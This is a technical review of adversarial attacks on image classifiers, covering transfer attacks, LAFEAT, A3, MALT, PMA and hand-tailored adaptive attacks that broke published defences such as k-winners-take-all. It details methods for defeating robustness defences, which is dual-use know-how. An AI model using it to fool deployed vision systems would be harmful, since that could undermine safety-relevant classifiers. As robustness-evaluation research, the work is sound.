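Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran more than 30 transfer attacks under the same conditions in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, a budget of 8/255, 100 iterations and ten surrogates, from ResNet-50 to recent vision transformers. Their tables use "AA" for average accuracy over the target networks, not for AutoAttack.

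On undefended targets, NAA was stronger than the other attacks that change how the gradient is computed. It left an average accuracy of 72.65%, compared with 80.07% for FIA and 91.58% for I-FGSM, which is essentially PGD without the random start. Li and colleagues then improved the optimiser. At each iteration, it now adds noise to the image, resizes and shifts it at random, drops patches of the perturbation, and uses momentum. With this optimiser, NAA no longer had an advantage, leaving 42.60% compared with 42.42% for an attack using the ordinary gradient.

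They also tested three adversarially trained ImageNet networks with high robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The table gives the average accuracy of these three networks in per cent. The first three rows are averages over the ten ordinary surrogates.

| Attack | Plain optimiser | Improved optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 96.25 | 94.72 |
| FIA | 95.76 | 95.02 |
| NAA | 94.80 | 94.27 |
| I-FGSM, ordinary ResNet-50 as surrogate | 95.57 | 94.17 |
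| I-FGSM, adversarially trained ResNet-50 as surrogate | 91.83 | 86.37 |

NAA had done much better than MIM on ens3, but here it improved on I-FGSM by only about one and a half points with the plain optimiser and half a point with the improved one. Accuracy looks high partly because Li and colleagues chose photographs that ten ordinary networks all classified correctly, which makes them easier than average. Accuracy was still about 97% under the weakest attacks, so clean accuracy on these photographs was probably at least that high, and NAA lowered the three networks' accuracy by only two or three points.

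### Why NAA succeeded on ens3 and failed here

The smaller budget explains part of the difference. On undefended targets, raising the budget from 8 to 16 lowered accuracy under NAA from 72.65% to 44.67%. Li and colleagues also passed each image through the target's resizing and cropping, which earlier tests had left out. When they tested this step with I-FGSM images from a ResNet-50, it raised average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%, too little to explain much of the difference.

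The training method probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained network with the same budget of 16 and the same Inception-v3 surrogate as before, combining every attack with random transformations of the image. The table below shows their success rates converted to robust accuracy, beside the ens3 results for the same combined attacks.

| Network | MIM | FIA | NAA |
|---|---|---|---|
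| ens3 | 78.7 | 61.5 | 44.6 |
| Trained with PGD | 57.4 | 55.1 | 53.2 |
| Lead of ens3 | +21.3 | +6.4 | −8.6 |

The figures for ens3 fall by 34 points from left to right, and those for the PGD-trained network fall by four. Ens3 seems to be much the better defence under MIM but is the worse one under NAA, by about four standard errors if the two samples are independent. By the gain identity, most of ens3's lead under MIM arose because MIM overestimated its robust accuracy by more than that of the PGD-trained network.

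A likely reason is that ensemble adversarial training prepares a network for images built on a few surrogates, so a new way of building transferred images can get around it. PGD training uses the network's own gradients, which change throughout training, and the result depends less on how an outside attacker builds the images. Much of the PGD-trained network's error was also probably ordinary misclassification, since it misclassified more than 41% of the photographs even under the weakest attack in this test.

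The same study shows that NAA can be very effective against defences that clean up the image before classification. Against ComDefend, which compresses and reconstructs each picture, the attack success rate rose from 59.5% with MIM to 80.9% with NAA. Against feature distillation, a JPEG-based method, it rose from 62.5% to 83.2%.

Both studies tested NAA using surrogates with ordinary training. In the 2023 benchmark, replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate with an adversarially trained one lowered the robust networks' accuracy by 7.8 points with the improved optimiser, while replacing I-FGSM with NAA lowered it by 0.5 points. The choice of surrogate therefore mattered far more against strongly robust targets than the choice between these two attacks.

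### Adversarially trained surrogates

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, December 2025) examined this effect with a larger set of networks. It used four small surrogates and eight larger targets, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The attack was MIG, which follows integrated gradients on the pixels instead of on a hidden layer. The paper ran it on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255. Each figure under attack is the average target accuracy over 32 surrogate–target pairs, and the clean accuracy is the average over the eight targets.

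| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 64.3 | 78.3 |
| Ordinary | 48.09 | 32.88 |
| Adversarially trained | 13.16 | 26.58 |

Attacks built on ordinary surrogates lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained targets by 16 points, while those built on adversarially trained surrogates lowered it by 51. In the individual results, none of these targets kept more than 27.80% accuracy against an adversarially trained surrogate, and none fell below 38.85% against an ordinary one.

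Ordinary surrogates can still be better when the target is an ordinary network of a closely related design. Attacks crafted on an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.45%, compared with 11.95% when the DenseNet121 was adversarially trained.

Awad and colleagues think that adversarially trained networks rely on more general features. For a photograph of an ostrich, the attribution map of an adversarially trained DenseNet121 highlights the head, body and legs, while the map of the ordinary version highlights the feather texture and parts of the background. An attack on the body shape would plausibly fool more networks than one on the texture. The maps come from a few examples, so they mostly illustrate this idea rather than test it.

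These results don't show that transfer attacks have broken strong defences, because Awad and colleagues trained their networks at a budget of 2/255 and attacked them at 16/255, eight times as much. In their white-box tests, twenty steps of PGD at 5/255 left the same eight targets with an average accuracy of 10%, so an accuracy of 13.16% at 16/255 is no surprise. The experiment does show how badly attacks from an ordinary surrogate can overstate robustness. They left these targets with 48% accuracy at 16/255, although the targets have almost no robustness at that budget.

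Mądry and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017. Gradients from an independently trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network lowered the network's accuracy much more than gradients from an ordinary surrogate did. The effect therefore appears with three attacks and on both small and large images. None of these studies tested NAA with an adversarially trained surrogate, so it is unclear whether attacking the hidden layers would add anything when the surrogate is already good.

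### LAFEAT, a white-box attack through hidden layers

Attackers can also use the hidden layers of the target itself. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reported that networks trained by Mądry and colleagues' method resist input perturbations but are still highly vulnerable to perturbations of their hidden layers. An attacker normally can't alter activations directly, so has to change them by changing pixels. The Latent Attack in that paper performed about as well as PGD.

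In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) suspected that some defences made the loss at the output uninformative for PGD while the hidden layers still gave useful gradients. They tested this on seven defences by adding a small classifier to a hidden block of the defended network and running 100 iterations of PGD on that classifier alone. Many of the resulting images also fooled the full network, even when the attack had used an early block.

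The seven included Feature Scatter, Interpolation, Sensible and Regularization, the four defences that lost their leads over TRADES. But AutoAttack exposes these four using only the output, so access to hidden layers was not necessary.

LAFEAT turns this observation into a full attack.

1. The attacker freezes the target and attaches a small classifier, or head, to each hidden block. A head averages each feature over the whole image and passes the averages through one linear layer to get a logit for each class. The attacker trains only the heads, usually on the target's training data.
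2. The attacker picks the most useful block by attacking each one together with the output. On most defences this was the last block but one, so the search can often be skipped. On a defence called Prototype Conformity Loss it was the sixth from the end.
3. The program combines the output's logits $z_o$ with the chosen head's logits $z_h$:

$$z=\beta\,\frac{z_o}{\sigma_o}+(1-\beta)\,\frac{z_h}{\sigma_h}.$$

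Here $\sigma$ is the lead of the true class over its nearest rival in each set of logits. If the output has a lead of 50 and the head a lead of 0.5, dividing each by its $\sigma$ gives both a lead of 1, so the larger logits don't dominate the smaller ones. The division also prevents the softmax saturation that stalls PGD. The program then takes gradient steps on the cross-entropy of $z$, starting at twice the budget and shrinking steadily to almost zero.

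Once an altered image fools the head, following the head further does not help, so the program sets $\beta$ to 1 and works on the output alone. If the attack still fails, the attacker tries other values of $\beta$ and then targets each wrong class in turn.

Each head is in effect a surrogate that shares its early layers with the target. The reasoning is similar to that behind NAA, but the attacker needs the target's weights to build the heads, and the heads resemble the target much more closely than the surrogate in an ordinary transfer attack does.

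Yu and colleagues report that LAFEAT was stronger than AutoAttack on a wide range of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 defences. It matched the best attack then on TRADES's public leaderboard. Its gain over AutoAttack on the TRADES network was probably small, because A3 later beat AutoAttack there by only 0.07 points. LAFEAT also uses momentum and targeted losses from earlier attacks, so its lead over plain PGD cannot be credited to the hidden layers alone.

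LAFEAT's running time depends on whether it succeeds on an image. The heads are small and need training only once per network, and Yu and colleagues found that using hidden features made successful attacks converge faster. When the attack fails on an image, the standard version runs 100 iterations for each of six values of $\beta$. On CIFAR-10, with one untargeted and nine targeted losses, that would come to as many as 6,000 iterations per image. Yu and colleagues report a lower maximum number of forward passes than AutoAttack's. But each LAFEAT iteration also needs a backward pass, whereas about 5,000 of AutoAttack's passes come from Square Attack, which needs none. LAFEAT may therefore be slower on a very robust network, where it fails on most images. A stronger version runs 1,000 iterations for each of ten values of $\beta$, which by the same count is up to 100,000 iterations per image.

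### What a high score under NAA is evidence for

A high robust accuracy under NAA shows that images built using one layer of one surrogate network seldom fool the target. This is useful to someone who keeps a network's weights secret and expects attackers to have only ordinary public networks, but it is weak evidence about attackers with anything better. The three robust networks in the 2023 benchmark had robust accuracies of 94% to 95% under NAA at 8/255, while a large adversarially trained Swin transformer in the earlier ImageNet comparison had only 59.56% under AutoAttack at half that budget. The differences in networks and photographs are too small to explain this gap.

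Comparing a new defence with a baseline needs even more care, because if one resembles the surrogate more than the other does, NAA will overestimate their robust accuracy by different amounts. A tester can reduce this problem by repeating the attack with several surrogates, at least one of them adversarially trained, and pooling the results image by image. It would be sensible to include an independently trained copy of each defence among the surrogates. Even that can miss many adversarial examples, since Feature Scatter did well in such a test but badly under AutoAttack.

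## Liu et al.'s Adaptive Auto Attack on nearly 50 defences

Feature Scatter, Interpolation, Sensible and Regularization all had their lowest scores under Adaptive Auto Attack (A3), which Liu and colleagues published in 2022. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), by Yao and colleagues, had already used the name Adaptive AutoAttack and the same abbreviation for a tool that searches for an attack suited to a particular defence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents a defence also called A3, so the label "A3" in a results table needs a citation.

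Liu and colleagues' A3 is PGD on the margin loss with two additions, learned starting directions and the discarding of hard images.

### ODI: starting from different outputs

PGD restarts from several random points to vary its attempts at each image, but on a robust network these attempts differ less than one would expect. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) found in *Diversity Can Be Transferred* that the logits at pairs of random starting points on a robust CIFAR-10 network were only 0.38 apart on average. Their method, output diversified initialisation (ODI), raised this distance to 6.41.

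ODI draws a random direction $w$ with one number between −1 and 1 for each class. It then changes the image so that the logits $z$ move in that direction:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^k+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\, w^{\top}z(x^k))\big).$$

With three classes and $w$ = (−0.7, 0.9, 0.1), the steps lower the first logit, raise the second and put little weight on the third. The step size $\eta$ usually equals the whole budget, and two steps are enough. PGD then starts from the resulting point, and the next restart begins with a new $w$.

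On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 20 restarts of 20 steps left 46.06% robust accuracy with random starting points and 44.45% with ODI. Tashiro and colleagues lowered the ODI result to 44.00% by raising the number of steps to 150. An earlier attack, MultiTargeted, which aims at a new wrong class in each restart, had reached 44.03% with sixty times as many steps.

### Learning which way to start

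Since ODI's directions are random, many are probably of little use against any given network. Liu and colleagues ran 50 restarts of ODI on eleven defended networks and kept the directions that led to a mistake. On all eleven networks, the components of these directions were biased one way or the other, whereas they would average about zero if the direction made no difference. The bias depended on the network. As with Feature Scatter, successful attacks on MMA, a variant of adversarial training, tended to begin by raising the true class's logit, and PGD overestimated MMA's robust accuracy by at least 6.5 points.

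Adaptive direction initialisation uses this bias. The first restart is ordinary ODI. The program then adds up the set $W$ of successful directions and keeps only the sign of each component,

$$\kappa_c=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{w\in W}w_c\Big).$$

In later restarts, it builds each new direction as follows.

- For the true class, it draws a number between −0.5 and 0.1 if the recorded sign is negative, or between −0.1 and 0.5 if the sign is positive.
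- It picks one wrong class at random and gives it −0.8 or 0.8, according to the recorded sign.
- For every other class, it draws a number between −1 and 1, as ODI does.

Suppose three attacks succeeded, with true-class components of −0.6, 0.2 and −0.5. Their sum, −0.9, is negative, so later draws for the true class will be negative five times out of six. If the sign for the chosen wrong class is positive, a typical new start lowers the true class's logit slightly and raises the chosen wrong class's logit strongly. On CIFAR-10, the other eight components stay random, which keeps the restarts different from one another.

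The program learns one set of signs for the whole network, so it can use the images it attacked successfully in the first restart to help attack the remaining ones.

### Discarding hard images

Most attacks spend the same number of iterations on every image the network still classifies correctly, although many of these images will never be misclassified. Liu and colleagues tested whether an attacker can recognise such images early. They attacked five networks with 2,000 iterations of ODI and marked the images that were eventually misclassified. They then repeated the attack and ranked all the images by margin loss. After 100 iterations, the marked images that were not yet misclassified were in the top 60%. Later they were in the top 5%, or even the top 0.1%. A very low loss is therefore a fair sign that more iterations would achieve nothing. Wang similarly argued for shortening AutoAttack,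 on the grounds that vulnerable images are often misclassified early and extra steps rarely change the others.

At the start of each restart, A3 sorts the images by loss and skips those at the bottom. The skipped share grows by 10 percentage points per restart up to 90%, then by 3.5 points up to 97%. The number of iterations starts at 25 and grows by 5 per restart up to 50. The schedule below is for 10,000 images and assumes that no attack ever succeeds.

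| Restart | Share skipped | Images attacked | Iterations each | Total iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10,000 | 25 | 250,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 9,000 | 30 | 270,000 |
| 3 | 20% | 8,000 | 35 | 280,000 |
| 4 | 30% | 7,000 | 40 | 280,000 |
| 5 | 40% | 6,000 | 45 | 270,000 |
| 6 | 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 250,000 |
| 7 | 60% | 4,000 | 50 | 200,000 |
| 8 | 70% | 3,000 | 50 | 150,000 |
| 9 | 80% | 2,000 | 50 | 100,000 |
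| 10 | 90% | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| 11 | 93.5% | 650 | 50 | 32,500 |
| 12 | 97% | 300 | 50 | 15,000 |

The last column adds up to about 2.15 million. Each restart also begins with seven steps in the chosen direction, which brings the total to 2.54 million, or an average of 254 steps per image. An image that A3 attacks only in the first restart gets 32 steps, and one that it attacks in all twelve gets 609.

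### Results on 47 networks

Liu and colleagues tested 35 networks on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A3 gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47. The average difference was 0.1 percentage points, or ten images out of 10,000.

Robust accuracy was more than 0.2 points lower under A3 than under AutoAttack on six CIFAR-10 networks. These were MMA, Atzmon and colleagues' neural level sets (which fell from 40.22% to 39.83%), and the four defences that lost their leads over TRADES. The largest difference was 0.46 points, on Regularization. On the other 41 networks, the difference was between 0.02 and 0.16 points. A3's gains over AutoAttack were therefore largest on networks where some simpler gradient attack had already failed badly.

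On average, AutoAttack needed 10.4 times as many forward passes as A3 and 5.4 times as many backward passes. Much of the difference in forward passes arises because A3 leaves out Square Attack. The difference was much smaller on Feature Scatter, Interpolation and Sensible, where AutoAttack used about 2.7 times as many forward passes and 1.5 times as many backward passes.

A3 made between 5.2 and 5.5 million backward passes on each of these three networks, more than twice the maximum of 2.54 million calculated above from the published schedule. On the most robust CIFAR-10 network, it made 2.2 million. Liu and colleagues state that they used the same settings for every defence, but they presumably ran the attack for longer on these three.

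A3 also did slightly better than AutoAttack on three defended ImageNet networks, by 0.02 to 0.14 points on 5,000 images. With an L2 budget, the two attacks tied on one ImageNet network at 29.62%.

### What each part contributes

Liu and colleagues tested whether the learned directions matter by reversing them. Every attack in the table had five restarts of 30 iterations, and none discarded any images. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent.

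| Network | Reversed directions | ODI | Adaptive directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.81 | 59.80 | 59.63 |
| MART | 56.86 | 56.58 | 56.48 |
| Feature Scatter | 40.90 | 38.68 | 38.29 |
| Sensible | 41.14 | 37.95 | 37.19 |
| Interpolation | 55.47 | 42.52 | 40.01 |
| Regularization | 24.82 | 9.99 | 7.75 |

The starting direction changed the result by 15 points on Interpolation, but by only 0.2 on Carmon and colleagues' network. The learned signs clearly carry information about networks like Interpolation. However, random directions came within 2.5 points of adaptive ones in every case, so most of the benefit was available without the learned signs.

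Even the reversed directions beat PGD, by 11 points on Interpolation and 28 on Regularization. PGD ran for 100 iterations instead of 150, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Moving well away from the original image seems to have mattered more than the direction of the move.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues added both parts of A3, adaptive directions and discarding, to four gradient attacks, with 500 iterations per image. This lowered robust accuracy on Feature Scatter from between 38.56% and 55.00%, depending on the attack, to between 36.70% and 36.75%. Discarding accounted for 1.2 to 1.7 points of the drop because it freed iterations for images on which the attacks could still succeed.

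A3 also finished first among 1,681 teams in an outside competition on white-box attacks, which Alibaba and Tsinghua University ran in 2021 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. The organisers tested every entry on the same platform, using 13 CIFAR-10 defences and two ImageNet ones in the first two stages. In the final stage, A3 achieved an average misclassification rate of 51.10%. The result is good evidence that A3 was efficient under shared limits, but the score is not comparable with the robust accuracies in Liu and colleagues' paper because the competition used its own mix of networks.

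### What a correction of 0.1 points can change

Images that A3 skips count as robust, so the measured robust accuracy is too high if a longer attack would have fooled the network on any of them. Skipping can't make it too low, because it adds no successful attacks. Poor starting directions also can't make it too low, so the 55.47% that reversed directions gave for Interpolation is a valid upper bound, though a poor estimate.

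The overestimate could still be uneven across defences. If a defence multiplies all its logits by 100, the order of the margin losses stays the same and A3 skips the same images. But a defence that inflated the logits of its most fragile images would move them to the bottom of the list, and A3 might stop attacking them after 32 steps. It is sensible to run AutoAttack as well and pool the results image by image, because Liu and colleagues compare totals, and a lower total does not guarantee that A3 succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did.

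By the gain identity, a correction of 0.1 points to one network changes its gap with another only if the other network's correction is different. Among the 41 networks with corrections of 0.02 to 0.16 points, no gap can change by more than 0.14 points.

Only one pair among the 47 networks swapped ranks between AutoAttack and A3. Under AutoAttack, a network trained with RLPE scored 59.66% and another called Geometry scored 59.64%. Under A3, they scored 59.51% and 59.53%. Each gap amounts to two images. Even if the two networks disagreed on only 100 images under attack, the standard error of the gap would be 0.1 points, five times the gap. The attacks on Geometry also used a slightly smaller perturbation budget, 0.031 instead of 8/255, so neither ranking is evidence that one network is more robust than the other.

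The four defences that lost their leads over TRADES were already far behind it under AutoAttack, and A3 widened those gaps by less than half a point.

### MALT: choosing better targets

On ImageNet, AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, out of 999. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, point out that these need not be the easiest to reach. MALT instead ranks each candidate class $t$ by

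$$\frac{z_y-z_t}{\|\nabla z_y-\nabla z_t\|},$$

the logit gap divided by the rate at which the attacker can close it. Suppose one class is 2 behind the true class, with a gradient difference of length 10, and another is 6 behind, with a length of 60. Their scores are 0.2 and 0.1, so MALT prefers the class with the lower logit. For a linear classifier, Melamed and colleagues prove that the lowest score identifies the class that needs the smallest L2 change. Real networks are only roughly linear over such distances, but that may be enough to put the classes in a useful order.

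The program scores the 100 classes with the highest logits and runs targeted APGD on the nine that score best. In two of their ImageNet examples, the successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, so AutoAttack's targeted attacks had never tried them.

Across five ImageNet networks, MALT lowered robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack, or one to three images out of 5,000. On four CIFAR-100 networks, the difference was between zero and 0.07 points. MALT also succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, which is stronger evidence for MALT than lower robust accuracy alone. It was about five times faster on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100. Melamed and colleagues give no results for CIFAR-10, where choosing targets better could not help because AutoAttack already tries all nine.

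### PMA: a loss made from probabilities

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, changed the loss instead of the targets. Their probability margin attack (PMA) raises $p_m-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class and $p_m$ that of its strongest rival. The gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla(p_m-p_y)=p_y\,\nabla(-\log p_y)+p_m\,\nabla(\log p_m).$$

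The term with $p_y$ is the cross-entropy gradient, which pushes towards all the rival classes at once. The other term pushes towards only the strongest rival. When $p_y$ is 0.9 and the strongest rival's probability is 0.05, the cross-entropy term has 18 times the weight of the other. At 0.45 and 0.40, the weights are almost equal, so the attack concentrates more on the strongest rival as its probability approaches $p_y$.

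PMA takes 100 steps. The first 25 only lower the probability of the true class, and the remaining 75 use the full loss. Xie and colleagues tested it on 29 highly ranked RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It beat AutoAttack on two, tied on one, and was behind by less than 0.4 points on the other 26, while taking about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. Xie and colleagues claim three wins on CIFAR-10, but their table shows two wins and the tie. PMA+, which adds a targeted APGD run, gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 networks, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in about a quarter of the time.

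All these networks are adversarially trained, and AutoAttack already worked well on them. PMA would probably fail on a network with a saturated softmax, because both terms of its gradient are zero when $p_y$ rounds to 1 and $p_m$ to 0. MALT's APGD avoids this problem by using the difference-of-logits ratio.

Xie and colleagues also report that PMA beat Liu and colleagues' A3 (AAA in their tables) by at least 0.5 points on seven CIFAR-10 networks. They limited both attacks to 100 steps, when A3 would normally still be in its third restart. The largest gap, 5.3 points, may be a copying error, because the same figures for A3 and another attack appear beside two different networks. With its full schedule, A3 had reduced that network, by Gowal and colleagues, to 65.78% robust accuracy, compared with 65.86% for PMA+ and 65.82% for a combination of 17 attacks.

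A CIFAR-100 network by Gowal and colleagues appears in all three studies, which allows a direct comparison.

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PMA | 37.20 |
| AutoAttack | 36.88 |
| A3 | 36.86 |
| PMA+ | 36.85 |
| MALT | 36.81 |

The last four figures differ by at most seven images. Years of work on better attacks have mostly made attacks on an ordinary adversarially trained network faster.

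The exception on CIFAR-10 is a classifier by Bai and colleagues, the only one of the ten networks with an unusual mechanism. It blends the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. It ranked third under AutoAttack with 68.06%, but the 17 attacks together reduced it to 67.07% and moved it to fifth. The new gaps are still small, about 0.1 and 0.5 points, but the classifier lost 0.99 points while the other nine networks lost between 0.07 and 0.18.

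The choice of test images can matter far more than any of these refinements. Xie and colleagues collected a million captioned web photographs without class labels and counted an image as robust if the network's prediction stayed the same under attack. By this measure, the top five ImageNet networks scored above 59% on ImageNet's own test images and below 19% on the web photographs. Many of those photographs probably fit none of ImageNet's classes, so the highest-scoring class would have only a slight lead. On the web photographs, a blended classifier ranked first under PGD with 29.5%, almost seven points ahead of the next network, but second under PMA with 17.4%.

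### The position in 2026

*SDM* (2026) introduced another white-box attack in May and reports state-of-the-art success rates with about as much computation as earlier methods. Even if it beats other single attacks, it may not beat AutoAttack. PMA beat other single attacks in 2024 but trailed AutoAttack on 26 of 29 networks.

New defence papers still tend to report AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, from June 2026, says it is widely regarded as the most reliable benchmark. Researchers have little reason to switch for ordinary adversarially trained networks, because RobustBench's older entries already have AutoAttack figures and the newer attacks would change most of them by about a tenth of a point. The faster attacks are most useful to researchers who would otherwise shorten AutoAttack or use only twenty steps of PGD.

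## Attacks written by hand for one defence

AutoAttack and its faster successors run much the same search on every network. An adaptive attack is one that a person has tailored to the defence under test, usually after reading its paper and code. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defences this way, all accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, and found every one much weaker than its designers had claimed. They write that almost all the designers had run adaptive attacks of their own, although the paper's own case studies mention at least three defence papers without one.

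### From reading the paper to a working attack

The attacker first looks for a reason why the designers' attacks might have failed. They may have stopped too early or ignored randomness in the defence, or their loss may be badly scaled. The attacker tests this guess with a small experiment, then writes a new loss, chooses a way to maximise it, and starts again if the result is poor. Tramèr and colleagues stay as close as they can to plain gradient descent and add complications only when a simpler attack fails, because simple attacks are easier to diagnose.

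Most of the work goes into designing the loss, which has to be easy for gradient descent to follow. It also has to be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always makes for a stronger attack. Cross-entropy fails this second condition against The Odds are Odd, a defence that tries to detect adversarial images. The defence measures the predicted class's lead over the other logits, adds random noise to the image, and rejects the image if the lead shrinks too much. PGD with cross-entropy makes the wrong class's lead abnormally large, and that lead shrinks so much under noise that the defence would reject the image even if PGD maximised the loss perfectly.

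The new attack took an unaltered picture $x_t$ from another class and minimised

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

so that the altered image $x'$ had the same logits as an ordinary photograph. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Against this attack, the detector caught 17% of the images, or 10% in a slower version with ten kinds of noise. Averaging the loss over random noise lowered the rate to zero, and every altered image fooled the classifier.

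Attacks on other defences needed hardly any new design. Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, and its paper reported 48.4% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.01 under attacks that included ten-step PGD. Tramèr and colleagues lowered this to 26% by tripling the step size. Accuracy was 20% with 50 iterations, 10% with 250, and 7% with three restarts. They then switched to a gradient attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the class boundary, which lowered accuracy to 5%, and to 0% after a few repeats.

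The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for five of the 13 defences. The budget is 8/255 or 0.031, except for Ensemble Diversity (0.01) and EMPIR's claimed figure (0.1).

| Defence | Mechanism | Claimed | New attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Keeps only the largest activations | 50.0 | 0.16 | Estimates slopes over a wide area |
| Error-correcting codes | Each network predicts one bit of a code | 57 | under 5 | Removes an unstable logarithm, targets each wrong class |
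| Ensemble Diversity | Networks trained to disagree | 48.4 | 0 | Larger steps, more iterations, a second attack |
| EMPIR | Majority vote of networks with different numerical precision | 13.5 | 1.5 | Averages the networks' probabilities |
| Mixup Inference | Blends the image with random others | about 57 | 43.9 | Follows gradients through the blending |

Mixup Inference is the clearest example of a gain that nearly disappeared, because its baseline is the same network without the blending, which had 42.5% robust accuracy. The blending seemed to add about 14 points, but it added only 1.4 under the new attack. Even that could be an overestimate, since the blending made the attack slow and Tramèr and colleagues did not repeat it. The designers' adaptive attack had averaged the finished perturbations from several runs of PGD that ignored the blending. The new attack averaged the gradients at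 every step, so each step took the blending into account.

### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to make a network's gradients useless. An ordinary network passes each layer's output through an activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Their activation function keeps the $k$ largest values in the whole layer and sets the rest to zero. In the strongest setting, $k$ is a tenth of the layer's size.

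Suppose a layer outputs 5, 3.01, 3.00 and 1, and $k$ is 2. The layer passes on 5 and 3.01. If the attacker makes a slight change to the image that raises the third value to 3.02, the layer passes on 5 and 3.02 instead, and the second neuron's output becomes 0. If a later sum gives the second neuron a weight of +2 and the third a weight of −2, their combined contribution jumps from 6.02 to −6.04. This jump can cause others in later layers.

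The network is linear between jumps, so it has a gradient almost everywhere, but the gradient describes only the tiny region around the current image. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide enough layer, even a small change to the input almost always alters the set of winners. Training still works because it adjusts the weights rather than the image. A small change in the weights switches the winners for only a few training images, so the total loss barely changes.

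BPDA had already broken earlier defences whose gradients were unusable. This technique uses the real component in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Xiao and colleagues knew of no smooth approximation to their activation. Even if one existed, they argued, its errors would build up from layer to layer and make the attack fail.

On CIFAR-10 at 0.031, the new activation raised the lowest robust accuracy under Xiao and colleagues' white-box attacks from 0% to 13.1% with ordinary training, from 43.6% to 50.7% with adversarial training, and from 49.8% to 55.0% with TRADES. (Tramèr and colleagues quote the 50.7% figure as 50.0%.) Some earlier defences that hid their gradients had been easier to fool with attacks that did not use those gradients. Xiao and colleagues found instead that transfer attacks did worse than white-box ones on their networks,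 but they had not tried attacks that query the network itself. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a later study of defences against black-box attackers, describes their transfer test as weak and not adaptive.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, compared with 20 to 40 in the original tests. The loss fluctuated without a steady trend, and PGD seemed to find mistakes only by luck. They then plotted the true class's lead as the input moved in a random direction. Within a change of 0.1% to the input, the lead jumped to a new level, stayed roughly constant and jumped again.

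In an invented one-dimensional version, the loss falls by 0.2 across each stretch and jumps by 0.3 at its right-hand edge. Each stretch is a tenth of a pixel level wide. Moving right therefore raises the loss by 0.1 per stretch, but the gradient within every stretch is negative, so PGD moves left. An attacker who compares the loss eight levels to the right with the loss eight levels to the left spans 160 stretches and finds that the loss is 16 higher on the right.

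With 3,072 pixel values, the attacker does this for many random directions at once, much as HopSkipJump does, but weights each direction by the change in the loss instead of by a yes-or-no answer. A standard estimate is

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\delta_j\,\big[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\big],$$

where each $\delta_j$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The result approximates the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average over all the noisy copies of the image, and that average has a usable slope even though the original loss is full of jumps.

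Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 noisy copies with $\sigma$ equal to the whole budget of 8/255. They had proposed finite differences, which the formula above uses, but their printed formula averages gradients at these points. At 100 steps, the attack takes two million evaluations of the network per image. It reduced robust accuracy to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. AutoAttack had left a k-winners-take-all network with 18.5%.

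So the claimed gain of about seven points over adversarial training with ReLU became a deficit of about 40 points. The activation had made adversarial training worse, because if PGD can't find images that fool the network during training, the network never learns to classify them correctly.

### The multi-resolution ensemble

By 2024, designers of new defences usually reported accuracy under AutoAttack. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) did so for a defence that needs no adversarial training. The defence turns each CIFAR image into four copies at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, adds random noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour, and scales them all back up. A network based on ResNet-152 receives the four copies together. A small classifier on each hidden layer then makes its own prediction, much like the heads LAFEAT uses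 for attack.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that an image altered to fool the last layer usually leaves the middle layers' predictions intact, so they combine the layers' predictions using a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer. The invented logits below are from three layers for an image of a cat, and an attacker has fooled the third layer.

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
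|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 1 | 20 |

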